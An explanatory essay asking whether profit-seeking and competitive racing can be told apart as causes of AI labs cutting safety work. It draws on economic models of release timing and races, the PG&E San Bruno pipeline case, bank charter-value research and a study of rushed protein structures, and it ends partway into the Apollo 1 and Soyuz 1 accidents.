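# Whether profit-seeking and racing can be separated as causes of risk-taking by AI labs

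## What it means to blame profit or racing for a safety shortcut

AI labs are the companies and other organisations that develop the most capable AI models. People who think that labs cut safety work usually blame the pursuit of money or the race between labs, and often both together. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, wrote *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) to ask the whole industry to slow down. He warns that AI can become more dangerous because of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives".

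Taken literally, the phrase means that commercial incentives cause the race and the race causes the damage, which implies that without those incentives there would be no race. But elsewhere in the essay Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would buy time for safety work without giving up "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A country's lead is not a commercial incentive, so even on his account, more than money is at stake in going fast.

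Separating profit-seeking from racing as causes of a safety shortcut would require knowing what the lab would have done if it had wanted the same money but had no rivals, and what it would have done if it had faced the same rivals but had no interest in money. Nobody can rerun a real lab's history to find out, so much of the evidence comes from models, experiments and comparisons between organisations. All of these depend on using the terms "profit-seeking" and "racing" carefully.

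### The terms

A *safety shortcut* is a decision to test or safeguard a model less, or to train or release it sooner, than the developer would judge prudent without outside pressure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, describes one such pattern, in which a lab cuts short a planned evaluation because a rival has just announced a better model. The standard is the developer's own judgement, so a lab that tests little because it honestly believes its model is harmless is not taking a shortcut, even if it is badly wrong.

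"Outside pressure" has to include more than rivals. The same survey mentions the quarterly pressure on listed companies to show investors progress, which leaves little room for safety work that takes months or years. If only rivals counted, the definition would attribute every shortcut to racing before any case was examined. The financial incentive itself has to count for the same reason. An owner with no investors or competitors takes a shortcut if he skips a test to save money but would have thought it worth running if it were free.

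*Profit-seeking* means choosing actions for the money they bring to the organisation or its owners, as when a lab skips a round of testing to save money. It can also lead a lab to be more careful, for example by paying for the testing because customers will pay more for a reliable model. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the ordinary reasons why a company that cares only about money would still make safe products: buyers avoid dangerous ones, accidents ruin reputations, courts award damages and governments respond with rules. It also argues that each reason is weaker for AI than for most industries, partly because buyers can't judge how safe a complex model is.

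*Racing* means acting faster because the reward depends on arriving before others, as when a lab brings a training run forward by two months because the first to finish will sign up the big customers. Two firms that undercut each other's prices are competing but not racing, because neither gains anything from acting first. A race can also go on without a finishing line, as when a lab tries to stay ahead year after year. A lab has reason to race only if there is a *first-mover advantage*, the extra market share or strength that comes from deploying first. Askell and colleagues note that this advantage may not exist in AI. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

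In their account, a race to the bottom, to use Amodei's phrase, starts when one company speeds up by spending less on safety. Its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others have a reason to cut their own safety spending to win their places back. If they all do it, they may end up in much the same order as before, with riskier systems.

The *prize* is whatever the winner of a race gains over the losers. It can be profit, prestige, the fulfilment of a mission or national power. A small example is a contract that goes only to the first lab with a working product. Amodei has used the word more loosely. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that AI could earn "literally trillions of dollars per year" and was "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would struggle to restrain it at all. The narrower sense matters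 here because labs can stand to earn a great deal of money even when the prize is small. If the winner earns $10 billion and the runner-up earns $9 billion, they earn $19 billion between them, but the prize is only $1 billion.

A *winner-take-all market* is one in which a small lead brings most of the reward. For example, a lab that arrives three weeks early might take $18 billion of a $19 billion market. The example most often suggested is the market for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent people at most cognitive tasks. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how labs use their own models internally, suggests that the first lab to build AGI could gain a market advantage that the others never overcome. This conjecture is important, but it concerns a market that doesn't exist yet.

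### What an actor wants, and how the reward works

Profit-seeking is a motive, while racing is behaviour that makes sense only when the reward depends on rank or arrival time. An actor can seek profit without racing, or race for some other reward.

To separate profit-seeking from racing, it helps to imagine changing one and leaving the other alone. Suppose a lab's owners sign away all its future earnings, but its staff still believe that whoever builds AGI first will decide how the world uses it. The lab still has a reason to hurry, even though the desire for money is gone. Now suppose the owners want money as much as ever, but a law splits the earnings from AGI equally among all the labs, regardless of when each one builds it. The owners no longer have a reason to beat other labs to the money.

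An actor can therefore have either, both or neither:

| | The reward depends on arriving first | The reward does not depend on arriving first |
|---|---|---|
| **The actor wants money** | Two labs that prepare to sell shares to the public while each tries to outbuild the other | A lab that expects to be the only seller |
| **The actor wants something else** | A state that wants a strategic lead over another state | A public institute that builds a model as a public good |

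OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are the obvious example of labs that are both seeking profit and racing. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* describes both as heading for a stock-market listing, tentatively by the end of the year, amid a "ruthless commercial race".

Askell and colleagues consider a company that seeks profit without racing because it can keep out all future competitors. They think it would probably still have some market incentive to make its product safe, but a weaker one than if it faced competition. Such a company could skimp on testing even without a rival.

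States can race without a profit motive. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), nations race to AGI because the first to reach it has at least a slim chance of controlling it and the second has none.

Apertus, a Swiss model built by universities, research funders and supercomputing centres, is an example of AI development driven by neither profit nor racing. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, offer it as proof that developers can work for the public instead of for private gain. It may be relevant that Apertus is not competing to be the most capable model in the world.

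The grid works better for decisions than for organisations, but even a single decision can fit two cells. Hindustan Times also reports that OpenAI set an internal model to work on one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, after seeing online rumours that Anthropic had already solved it. Because a rumour about a rival prompted the work and no customer was waiting for the proof, this looks like a race for prestige. Yet people inside the company saw the result as a win in the commercial race, and prestige is worth something to a firm about to sell its shares. The people who made the decision might not be able to say which cell it belongs in.

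Profit and racing considerations sometimes favor different choices. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that Anthropic could have released a chatbot before ChatGPT but waited because it was unsure that it wanted to "kick off a race", and that the delay had "real commercial consequences". If that is right, a company with an interest in making money gave some up to avoid starting a contest to be first. He is describing his own company, so his account deserves some skepticism.

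### Which one is the root?

Granting that the two are different things, one could still be the source of the other. People hold roughly three views on this.

On one view, profit-seeking is the root cause, and racing is the form it takes when several firms want the same market. Schneier and Sanders argue that companies choose to retrain ever larger models at enormous cost because of market incentives, not because the technology forces them to. They quote the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's 2021 remark that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism". According to *AI companies are just companies*, a column on a Chinese-language site of the Financial Times, "profit will win every time" when the pursuit of returns conflicts with a lab's principles. If this view is right, labs would stop rushing if there were no returns to pursue.

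This view has some merit, since few firms would race in a market where nobody expected to make money. But the column asserts its claim about profit without testing it, and adds that profit and the common good agree in most cases. Schneier and Sanders are mainly concerned with who benefits from AI and who bears its burdens, and they say explicitly that slowing its progress should not be the goal. Their essay also describes a case that doesn't fit the view well, in which Chinese developers give models away, possibly to gain national influence rather than returns for shareholders.

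Others see racing as the root cause and profit as one of several prizes. Steven Adler, a researcher who left OpenAI, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that even if a lab truly wants to develop AGI responsibly, others can cut corners to catch up, which "pushes all to speed up". Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described a race in which the prize is the mission itself. According to Fortune (2026), he said that staff there understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would be as responsible. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* described a similar pressure in 2020. If only one party can control a powerful system, everyone with a stake in how the world first uses it has a reason to hurry.

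Coxon's description is a problem for an assumption that Askell and colleagues made in 2019. They treated companies as seeking only profit. They said they did not believe this but took it to be the worst case, since a company's other motives, such as wanting to benefit people, would "rarely push against" responsible development. That seems right for a lab working alone, but when a lab is racing against developers it distrusts, its wish to benefit people becomes a reason to go faster.

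Theory gives this view some further support. In a model from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms in a large enough market race to AGI even though achieving it has negative expected value for them. Askell and colleagues had earlier sketched how this could happen. A company might release a system it considered worse for itself than no system at all, if it thought a rival's system would be even worse for it. In such a case, the desire for money is a poor explanation of what the firms did, even if they care about nothing else.

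Profit and racing are hard to separate because, for companies with investors, a large part of what they are racing for is money. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) concedes that there may be some profit in safe AI, and blames competition for distorting the calculation. But it also notes that labs, whatever they declare about their purpose, are private companies with an incentive to gain market share. Testimony from former employees doesn't settle the question either, because employees are probably more willing to say that their colleagues hurry for the sake of humanity than for the sake of their shares.

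The remaining view is that the question has no general answer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) comes close to this view, stating that competition often acts through other factors, such as evaluation and release timing, and that its effects "need to be established within the setting being assessed". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two mechanisms without ranking them. The first is that companies have too little reason to prevent harms to third parties, which can be true even without a rival. The second is that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor, and the report applies the same concern to countries. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, goes further and finds, in an economic model, that the share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on the order in which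 one removes the causes.

The claim that blame for a safety shortcut can't be divided into shares for profit and racing is stronger than the claim that both matter. Anyone who makes it has to show why the division would fail even with good data. Particular cases can still have clear answers. If a lab cancels one test on the day a rival launches, and its budget hasn't changed, that is fairly good evidence that racing caused the cancellation.

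### Why the diagnosis matters

Policies usually act on one cause and leave the other alone, and some may make the other worse. Schneier and Sanders want strong antitrust enforcement, which tends to keep firms numerous. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, spreading the same total resources over more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and raises the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives. Someone who mainly blames profit and someone who mainly blames racing could therefore want opposite decisions on the same merger of two labs. Amodei, by contrast, wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, which would change what they can gain from speed but not anyone's interest in money.

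A government-run AI project could remove private profit and the rivalry between domestic firms, but it would leave the rivalry between states. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recount in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Such a program might even intensify the rivalry between states, because Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and that the United States could provoke it into starting.

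## How profit-seeking leads to shortcuts when there is no rival

A company with no competitors still loses revenue while it tests a product it could be selling. If it also expects others to bear most of the harm the product might do, it can have a good financial reason to cut testing short.

### One firm's choice of when to release

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies this choice in an economic model with a single AI developer, then adds a second firm to see what competition changes. The developer doesn't know whether its product is safe or unsafe. It can release the product immediately, spend one period testing it and release it in the next if the test finds nothing wrong, or drop it.

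A safe product earns the firm a profit in every period it is on sale and gives customers a benefit beyond what they pay, called consumer surplus. An unsafe product causes a catastrophe as soon as it goes on sale, and the firm then withdraws it, which stops the damage. The firm pays for part of the harm (its liability). The rest, called a *hazard externality*, falls on others, so the firm ignores it. The test never fails a safe product but lets some unsafe ones through. It takes time but no money.

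Suppose that the profit is $1 billion a period, the liability is $2 billion and there is a 25% chance that the product is unsafe. The test catches 80% of unsafe products. If the firm delays release to run the test, it gives up a 75% chance of earning $1 billion in the first period, which is worth $0.75 billion. In return, it gets a 20% chance (80% of 25%) of catching an unsafe product and avoiding the $2 billion liability, which is worth $0.4 billion. The firm therefore does better by releasing at once. This is a safety shortcut, since the firm would have run the test if the delay had cost it nothing.

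More generally, let *p* be the chance that the product is unsafe, *t* the share of unsafe products that the test catches, *B* the profit and *L* the liability. If the two periods count equally, and the test is good enough to be worth considering, the firm prefers to release at once when

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *t* × *L*

In other words, the profit it would lose by waiting is larger than the liability the test would spare it. For society as a whole, the consumer surplus *C* matters as well as the profit, and so does the total harm *D*, including the part that the firm doesn't pay for. Immediate release is better for society when

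(1 − *p*) × (*B* + *C*) > *p* × *t* × *D*

The firm and society want the same timing at every level of risk only if *D* exceeds *L* in the same proportion as *B* + *C* exceeds *B*. Choi and colleagues express this as a condition on what the firm leaves out of its calculation:

(*D* − *L*) / *L* = *C* / *B*

The firm is neither too quick to release nor too cautious when the ratio of external harm to liability equals the ratio of consumer surplus to profit. If the first ratio is larger, the firm releases too readily, and if it is smaller, the firm is too cautious. A firm that had to pay for all the harm from a catastrophe would therefore be too cautious, because it would receive only part of the benefit of a safe product.

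Suppose that consumer surplus is also $1 billion a period and that the total harm from an unsafe product is $12 billion. The right liability is then $6 billion, which leaves $6 billion of external harm. The table shows both kinds of error, with liability set below and above that amount.

| | Gain from releasing at once | Cost of releasing at once | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm**, liability $2 billion, 25% risk | $0.75 billion | $0.40 billion | Release |
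| **Society**, 25% risk | $1.50 billion | $2.40 billion | Test first |
| **Firm**, liability $10 billion, 15% risk | $0.85 billion | $1.20 billion | Test first |
| **Society**, 15% risk | $1.70 billion | $1.44 billion | Release |

If the liability is $2 billion, external harm is five times the liability, while consumer surplus only equals profit. The firm releases immediately if the risk is below about 38%, although society would want it to test first if the risk is above 17%. If the liability is $10 billion, external harm is a fifth of the liability, and the firm tests first whenever the risk is above 11%. Between 11% and 17%, customers lose more from the firm's caution than everyone else gains.

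The desire for profit makes a firm respond to the costs and benefits that affect its own finances, which doesn't by itself make the firm reckless. It seems to me that profit-seeking would make AI developers reckless about catastrophic risks, since the worst harms they could cause are far larger than anything they would pay. But whether it does also depends on how much their customers gain, and nobody has a good estimate of either the harms or the gains for the most advanced models.

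The model also explains why a firm might release a product on which it expects to lose money at first. Suppose the chance that the product is unsafe is 40%, the liability is $2 billion and the firm's test catches only 30% of unsafe products. If the firm releases the product without testing it, it can expect to lose $0.2 billion in the first period. But the release in effect tests the product on the public, and reveals for certain whether it is safe. If it is, the firm goes on selling it, and if it isn't, the firm withdraws it and pays nothing more. Over both periods the firm can expect to make $0.4 billion, compared with $0.04 billion if it tests first.

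Choi and colleagues find that society would also choose not to wait for a test this weak. If the two periods are weighted equally, neither the firm nor society has any reason to wait for a test unless it catches more than half of unsafe products. Better tests therefore make a profit-seeking firm more willing to wait. But much of this assumes that the firm can withdraw the product and end the harm. A developer that has let anyone download its model can't do that, so what it learns from the release comes too late to be useful.

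### When the harm is larger than the firm

Choi and colleagues assume that policymakers can set liability at the right level. Limited liability may prevent this for very large harms. Under this legal rule, shareholders can lose what they have put into a company but not the rest of their property, so a court can order a company to pay any sum but can't collect more than the company has.

Suppose the firm in the example has $2 billion and nothing else to lose. Even if the law makes it liable for the full $12 billion of harm, it can pay only $2 billion before going bankrupt. It therefore makes the same choice as a firm whose legal liability is $2 billion, and releases at once at a 25% risk. The prospect of losing $6 billion would have given it the right incentive, but it doesn't have that much to lose.

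The problem gets worse as the possible harm grows. If an unsafe product would do $120 billion of damage, society would want the firm to test at any risk above about 2%, and would prefer no product at all above about 8%. The firm would still release the product immediately at any risk below 38%, because once the harm is large enough to bankrupt the firm, making the harm ten times worse doesn't change its calculation.

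This matters for AI because the harms people worry about most are ones no company could pay for. A rule requiring testing before release can still work in such cases, because it doesn't rely on collecting money from the firm afterwards. The threat of a lawsuit works better for harms the company could pay for and stay solvent.

### Pacific Gas and Electric

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a real monopoly with no rival to race, shows what the same trade-off can look like inside a company. On 9 September 2010, one of its gas pipelines burst under a residential neighborhood in San Bruno, California. The fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. The line was one of three that together supplied all the natural gas used in San Francisco and along the peninsula, according to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates PG&E.

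Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) was deciding how to maintain old pipes, not whether to release a new product, but it also had to weigh saving money now against preventing harm later. The California Public Utilities Commission sets PG&E's rates to cover its costs and give its shareholders a return. If the company then spends less than planned, the shareholders can gain.

In *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011), the US National Transportation Safety Board identified two main causes: in 1956 PG&E installed a badly welded section of pipe with a visible flaw, and its later inspection program failed to find it. The board also criticised the company for taking 95 minutes to stop the gas, and blamed regulators for exempting older pipelines from a pressure test that would probably have exposed the flaw. The board's statement of causes does not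 mention money.

The evidence about money comes mainly from the *Opening Brief of the Consumer Protection and Safety Division* (2013), written by the CPUC's prosecuting staff. They relied on an audit by their expert witness, Gary Harpster, of PG&E's gas transmission and storage business from 1996 to 2010. According to the staff, PG&E underspent on safety by $156 million between 1997 and 2010. Over the same years, the business earned more than $400 million above its authorised return, and the staff wrote that PG&E agreed with that figure.

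Much of this legal brief consists of PG&E's internal documents, though it was written for one side of the case. In 2008 the company approved a budget for maintenance projects 47% below what the gas transmission business had asked for. The business described the 2009 cuts as "very deep" and said they left it unable to pay for all of its highest-priority work. The number of unionised maintenance workers fell from a peak of 302 to 220 between 1998 and 2010.

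PG&E also moved to cheaper inspections. The more thorough method sends a device full of sensors through a pipe to detect dents, thin walls and cracks. In the cheaper method, crews dig where corrosion seems likely. PG&E used the thorough method on an average of 125 miles of pipe a year from 2005 to 2008, but on only 26 miles a year in 2009 and 2010. In its program review for 2008, PG&E wrote that its engineers would "strongly prefer" the thorough method on the pipes under the highest stress, but that this was "not financially viable at current funding rates".

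This is probably the clearest evidence in the brief of a safety shortcut. The people responsible for judging what was prudent wanted a better inspection but couldn't get one because of the company's budget, and no competitor was involved.

PG&E could not easily blame the regulator for the shortage of funds. In 1992 the CPUC authorised all the money PG&E had requested for replacing old pipelines, and made clear that it wanted all of it spent on that work. PG&E replaced about 24 miles of transmission pipeline a year until 2000, when it moved the remaining work into a different program, and about 4.4 miles a year after that. In a later decision that the staff quote, the CPUC put the resulting shortfall at about 160 miles and named Line 132, which burst, among the pipelines affected.

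It is harder to say where the savings went. The staff list bonuses, dividends, spending on the company's public image and on ballot campaigns, and $2.3 billion of share buybacks. They also quote a PG&E statement that any savings beyond those it expected "would accrue to shareholders". But the buybacks alone were almost fifteen times the alleged underspending, and money saved on inspections can't be distinguished from a company's other money. Overland Consulting had the same difficulty when it audited PG&E's distribution lines, the smaller pipes that carry gas to customers, for the CPUC. Overland blamed ineffective management but could not say exactly how PG&E had spent the money (Claims Journal, 2013).

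PG&E's side disputed that there was any underspending. The consulting firm Brattle compared twelve years of the company's spending with the amounts the CPUC had authorised, and concluded in *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures* that PG&E had spent at least that much. Brattle also argued that the audit for the regulator's staff was deficient. The two sides measured authorised spending differently, so the $156 million is best treated as a contested estimate. The changes in inspection methods and in the pace of replacement don't depend on that estimate.

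In April 2015, the commissioners voted unanimously to penalise PG&E for nearly 2,500 violations of safety rules, according to Courthouse News. The penalty was $1.6 billion, including $850 million for safety improvements to the gas system. The Los Angeles Times' *California regulators fine PG&E a record $1.6 billion in San Bruno blast* (2015) reported that shareholders would pay the whole penalty and that PG&E did not expect to appeal.

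Those violations don't establish why PG&E broke the rules. The staff had argued that the company's state of mind was irrelevant to whether it had complied, so they could win the case without proving a motive. An independent panel that the CPUC set up after the explosion came closer to identifying a motive. According to the CPUC, the panel listed "an overemphasis on financial performance" among the faults in PG&E's culture, but it also listed too many layers of management and too few managers with technical expertise.

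No one showed that the missing money would have prevented the explosion, either. The flaw was in a weld, and a method that looks for corrosion is poorly suited to finding it. More thorough inspections might have found it, but the NTSB pointed to the pressure test, which regulators did not require for a pipe of that age. PG&E could have run one anyway. I think there is strong evidence that a desire for profit led PG&E to cut corners, but weaker evidence that those particular cuts killed people.

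A rough calculation suggests why the prospect of a penalty might not have been enough to prevent the cuts. If the staff's estimate is right, PG&E saved $156 million and later paid a penalty of $1.6 billion, about ten times as much. A company that cared only about money and knew the size of the penalty in advance would still have made the cuts if it thought they raised the chance of a disaster by less than about 10 percentage points. Including lawsuits and repairs would lower that threshold, and including the chance that nobody would trace a disaster back to the cuts would raise it.

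But PG&E's position did not force it to act as it did. According to the staff's brief, PG&E knew in 2004 that Southern California Gas had decided to rely mainly on the thorough inspection method and planned to use it on about six times as many miles. Southern California Gas was also a shareholder-owned utility with its own territory and the same state regulator. Both companies had a profit motive and no competition, so these factors can't fully explain why PG&E inspected less.

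### Why secure profits can make a firm careful

A monopoly also has a stream of future profits that it could lose, which a struggling competitor lacks. Economists have debated how much this matters, mostly in the case of banks.

Michael Keeley set out the argument in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990). Because the government insures deposits, depositors have little reason to avoid a risky bank or demand more interest from it. If the bank gambles and wins, its owners keep the gains, and if it loses badly, the insurer covers much of the loss. This is limited liability again, with the insurer among those harmed. For a long time most American banks didn't gamble, even though this reasoning implies that every insured bank should.

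Keeley argued that a banking licence used to be worth a lot because rules that kept competitors out gave a bank profits for years to come. The owners would lose the value of those future profits, called the bank's *charter value*, if the bank failed. As competition increased, charter values fell, and owners had less to lose from taking risks. Keeley proposed this as a partial explanation for the wave of bank failures in the 1980s.

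To test it, he estimated the market power of large American banking companies from the ratio of their market value to the book value of their assets. Those with higher ratios held more capital against losses and paid less interest on large deposits that the government did not fully insure. The lower interest suggests that the depositors who stood to lose money thought these banks were safer. The pattern fits his account, although good management could also make a bank both valuable and safe.

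The same reasoning changes the AI developer example. Suppose the firm with $2 billion also has an existing business whose future profits are worth $4 billion, and a catastrophe would destroy that business. Its owners now stand to lose $6 billion, which happens to be the amount that gives them the right incentive when the total harm is $12 billion. At a 25% risk they would choose to test first, because they have more to lose, even though they want money as much as before.

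John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló replied in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) that this leaves out the bank's borrowers. In their model, the borrowers choose how risky the investments are, rather than the bank as in the models they criticised. A bank with few competitors can charge more for loans, and a borrower who owes more interest keeps less of the return from a safe project. Because bankruptcy limits the borrower's losses, a riskier project with a bigger possible payoff becomes more attractive. More loans then go unpaid, which makes the bank more likely to fail. Adding competitors therefore makes banks safer in their model.

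Boyd and De Nicoló identified a second effect that works against the one Keeley described, but they didn't show that owners with valuable charters stop caring about losing them. Theory alone can't determine which effect is larger in a given market. For AI, Keeley's argument seems to me the closer fit, at least for decisions about testing, because a lab decides for itself how much to test its models. Boyd and De Nicoló's argument would matter more where customers decide how dangerously to use the models.

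Even on Keeley's account, secure profits restrain a firm only if a disaster would end them. PG&E's customers had no other gas company to turn to after San Bruno, and five years later it was still their supplier. A monopoly that expects to survive its own accidents has less reason to fear them than a bank that would lose its licence. The amount at stake also matters. If the AI developer's product could do $120 billion of harm, its owners would choose the right time to release it only if they had at least $60 billion to lose, so the threat of losing the $4 billion business would make very little difference.

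## How racing leads to shortcuts when there is no profit

A developer that would lose everything in a disaster has a strong reason to be careful, but competition with a rival can outweigh it, even if nobody involved wants money. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed how this can happen using a small mathematical model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

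### A race with no money in it

Each team has a *capability*, a number for how good it is at building AI, and chooses a *safety level* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. Only the winner's safety level affects whether that AI works or causes a disaster. At a level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance that it works and a 30% chance of disaster.

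A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's *enmity*. Enmity is therefore the size of the prize, or how much more the team values winning than seeing a rival win. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it works, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues use the word "profitable" once, to describe a successful project, but their calculations don't include money. Two companies that want the same market could have an enmity of 1, and so could two states that distrust each other or two charities with incompatible ideas of what AI is for.

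The last parameter, µ, determines how much speed matters. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. If µ is large, the teams usually differ a lot in capability, and the better one wins even if it is careful. If µ is small, a team can easily overtake a better one by taking fewer precautions. A small µ therefore means a high *contest sensitivity*, which is how strongly the chance of winning the prize depends on arriving early.

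Suppose there are two teams, µ is 1, enmity is 1 and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. A team with no rival would choose total safety, because it would lose nothing by going slowly. If both teams choose total safety, each has a 50% chance of winning with an AI that is sure to work, so each team's expected value is 0.5.

If one team lowers its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected value rises to about 0.54 (59.5% of 0.9). The other team's expected value falls to about 0.41, which gives it a reason to cut its own precautions. The two keep undercutting each other until both reach a safety level of 0.5. A team that then went down to 0.4 would still gain speed, but the higher risk of its AI failing would lower its expected value from 0.25 to about 0.24.

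Each team now wins half the time, just as it did when both were careful, but the winner's AI causes a disaster half the time, so both teams are worse off than when they started. Neither can fix this alone, because a team that went back to total safety while its rival stayed at 0.5 would win only one race in eight. Both teams also care about avoiding disaster, because a team that causes one loses everything it values.

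The general result comes from weighing the gain from a small cut in safety against its cost. Call the number of teams *n*, the enmity *e* and the safety level *s*. A small cut raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and its AI is now more likely to fail in those cases. The gain and the cost balance when

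*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

If this comes to 1 or more, every team chooses total safety. The table shows some examples.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0% |

With two teams, either halving the enmity or doubling µ is enough to remove the danger. Even teams that badly want to win take full precautions if cutting them would gain too little speed.

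Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that teams take more risks when they know more. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% if each team learns its own capability, and stays at about 67% if each also learns the other's. When both capabilities are public, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, because if it were any more careful, the other team could overtake it and still have some chance of building an AI that works. A team with a large lead can be careful, so most of the danger comes from close races.

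This result depends on the strong assumptions that the teams can't make agreements and that every precaution slows them down. In practice, some safety work might get a product finished sooner by preventing failures along the way. Still, the model shows that teams could take safety shortcuts even if they don't want money and do care about the harm. Evidence is needed to determine whether people really cut corners for prizes other than money.

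### Scientists racing to publish

The best measurements come from structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Scientists in this field compete for *priority*, the recognition for publishing a discovery first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) asked whether this competition makes the scientists' work worse.

To find a protein's shape, a scientist grows crystals of it, fires X-rays at them and builds a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern. She can get a better result by spending longer on the crystals or the model, but the longer she spends, the more likely another team is to publish first. Important proteins attract more teams, so Hill and Stein predicted that scientists would rush the most important proteins and do their worst work on them.

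Hill and Stein tested this with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where most journals have required authors to deposit their protein structures since the late 1990s. Their main sample contained 20,434 structures, each the first released for its protein. The archive's software calculates unusually objective measures of quality, including how much detail the X-ray data contain, how well the model fits data that the scientist set aside while building it, and how many of the angles in the protein's backbone are implausible. They combined these three measures into one index. They measured speed as the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the finished structure, which leaves out the slow work of growing crystals.

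Competition was harder to measure because nobody records how much scientists worry about rivals. Hill and Stein counted a race when a second team deposited its own structure of the same or a very similar protein before the first team's became public. This method counts only races that both teams almost finished. About 8% of the structures from ordinary university and company laboratories were part of such a race.

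They estimated each protein's importance by predicting how often other scientists would cite the paper about it, using only facts available beforehand, such as which organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of importance with proteins at the 10th. In the ordinary laboratories, the more important proteins were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race, against a base rate of around 6%. Scientists finished the structures of these proteins about two and a half months sooner, and the structures' quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower, which is a large gap.

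The result doesn't seem to be due to careless scientists preferring important proteins. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, about three quarters of the quality gap remained, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

Important proteins might also be harder to work on, but adjusting for protein size, a strong predictor of quality, reduced the gap by only about 10%. For a better test, Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that map a wide range of proteins for others to use and care less about being first. Only 19% of their structures appeared in a paper, compared with 83% of those from ordinary laboratories.

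Ordinary laboratories and structural-genomics groups produced work of similar quality on unimportant proteins, but as importance rose, the ordinary laboratories fell further behind. They also spent less time on important proteins, while the structural-genomics groups spent slightly longer. Difficulty alone doesn't explain these differences, because it should have lowered the quality of both groups' work equally. From these differences, Hill and Stein estimate that competition makes scientists finish important structures more than four months sooner and lowers the quality of those structures by 0.4 standard deviations.

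This is a little over half of the original gap. The structural-genomics groups also did somewhat worse on important proteins, perhaps because they too care a little about being first, or because those proteins are harder for reasons other than size. Hill and Stein think 0.4 is probably an underestimate.

The result for structures that were actually in a race fits less well, because they took about five months less than others but were of almost the same quality. Hill and Stein attribute this to their crude measure of competition, since scientists react to rivals they fear, and the data show only the rivals who turned up. That is plausible, but it leaves the case for an effect on quality dependent on indirect comparisons. One of these compares human proteins, which are more likely to be in a race, with proteins from other organisms. The structures of human proteins were of lower quality, even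 though the proteins were, if anything, slightly less complex.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment that asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They told some, at random, that a rival team was almost certainly doing similar work, and the rest that probably nobody was. Those with a likely rival said they would submit a paper in 11 months, compared with 17 months for the others. But they planned to skip few checks, scoring only 3.4% lower on an index of six precautions, such as repeating key experiments. The scientists may have found it easier to admit to hurrying than to carelessness, or they may have expected to save time mostly by working harder. A larger survey of more than 8,000 researchers in several fields found broadly similar effects.

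A poor protein structure is much less dangerous than an unsafe AI model, and someone can usually make a better structure later. Hill and Stein estimate that later work recovers about three quarters of the lost quality and has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971. People might be more careful if their haste could kill someone, so this evidence is more useful for judging whether non-financial races produce shortcuts than for judging how dangerous those shortcuts would be.

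Structural biologists once had an informal custom for stopping such races. If one team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left that team to finish the work. The team could then get credit for being first without having to hurry. As the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained, the custom broke down, and scientists became secretive about what they were working on.

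### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

In 1961, President Kennedy committed the United States to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, largely because the Soviet Union was ahead in space. The two countries were competing for national prestige. Early in 1967, both had fatal accidents in new spacecraft within three months of each other, and people have blamed both accidents on the haste of the race.

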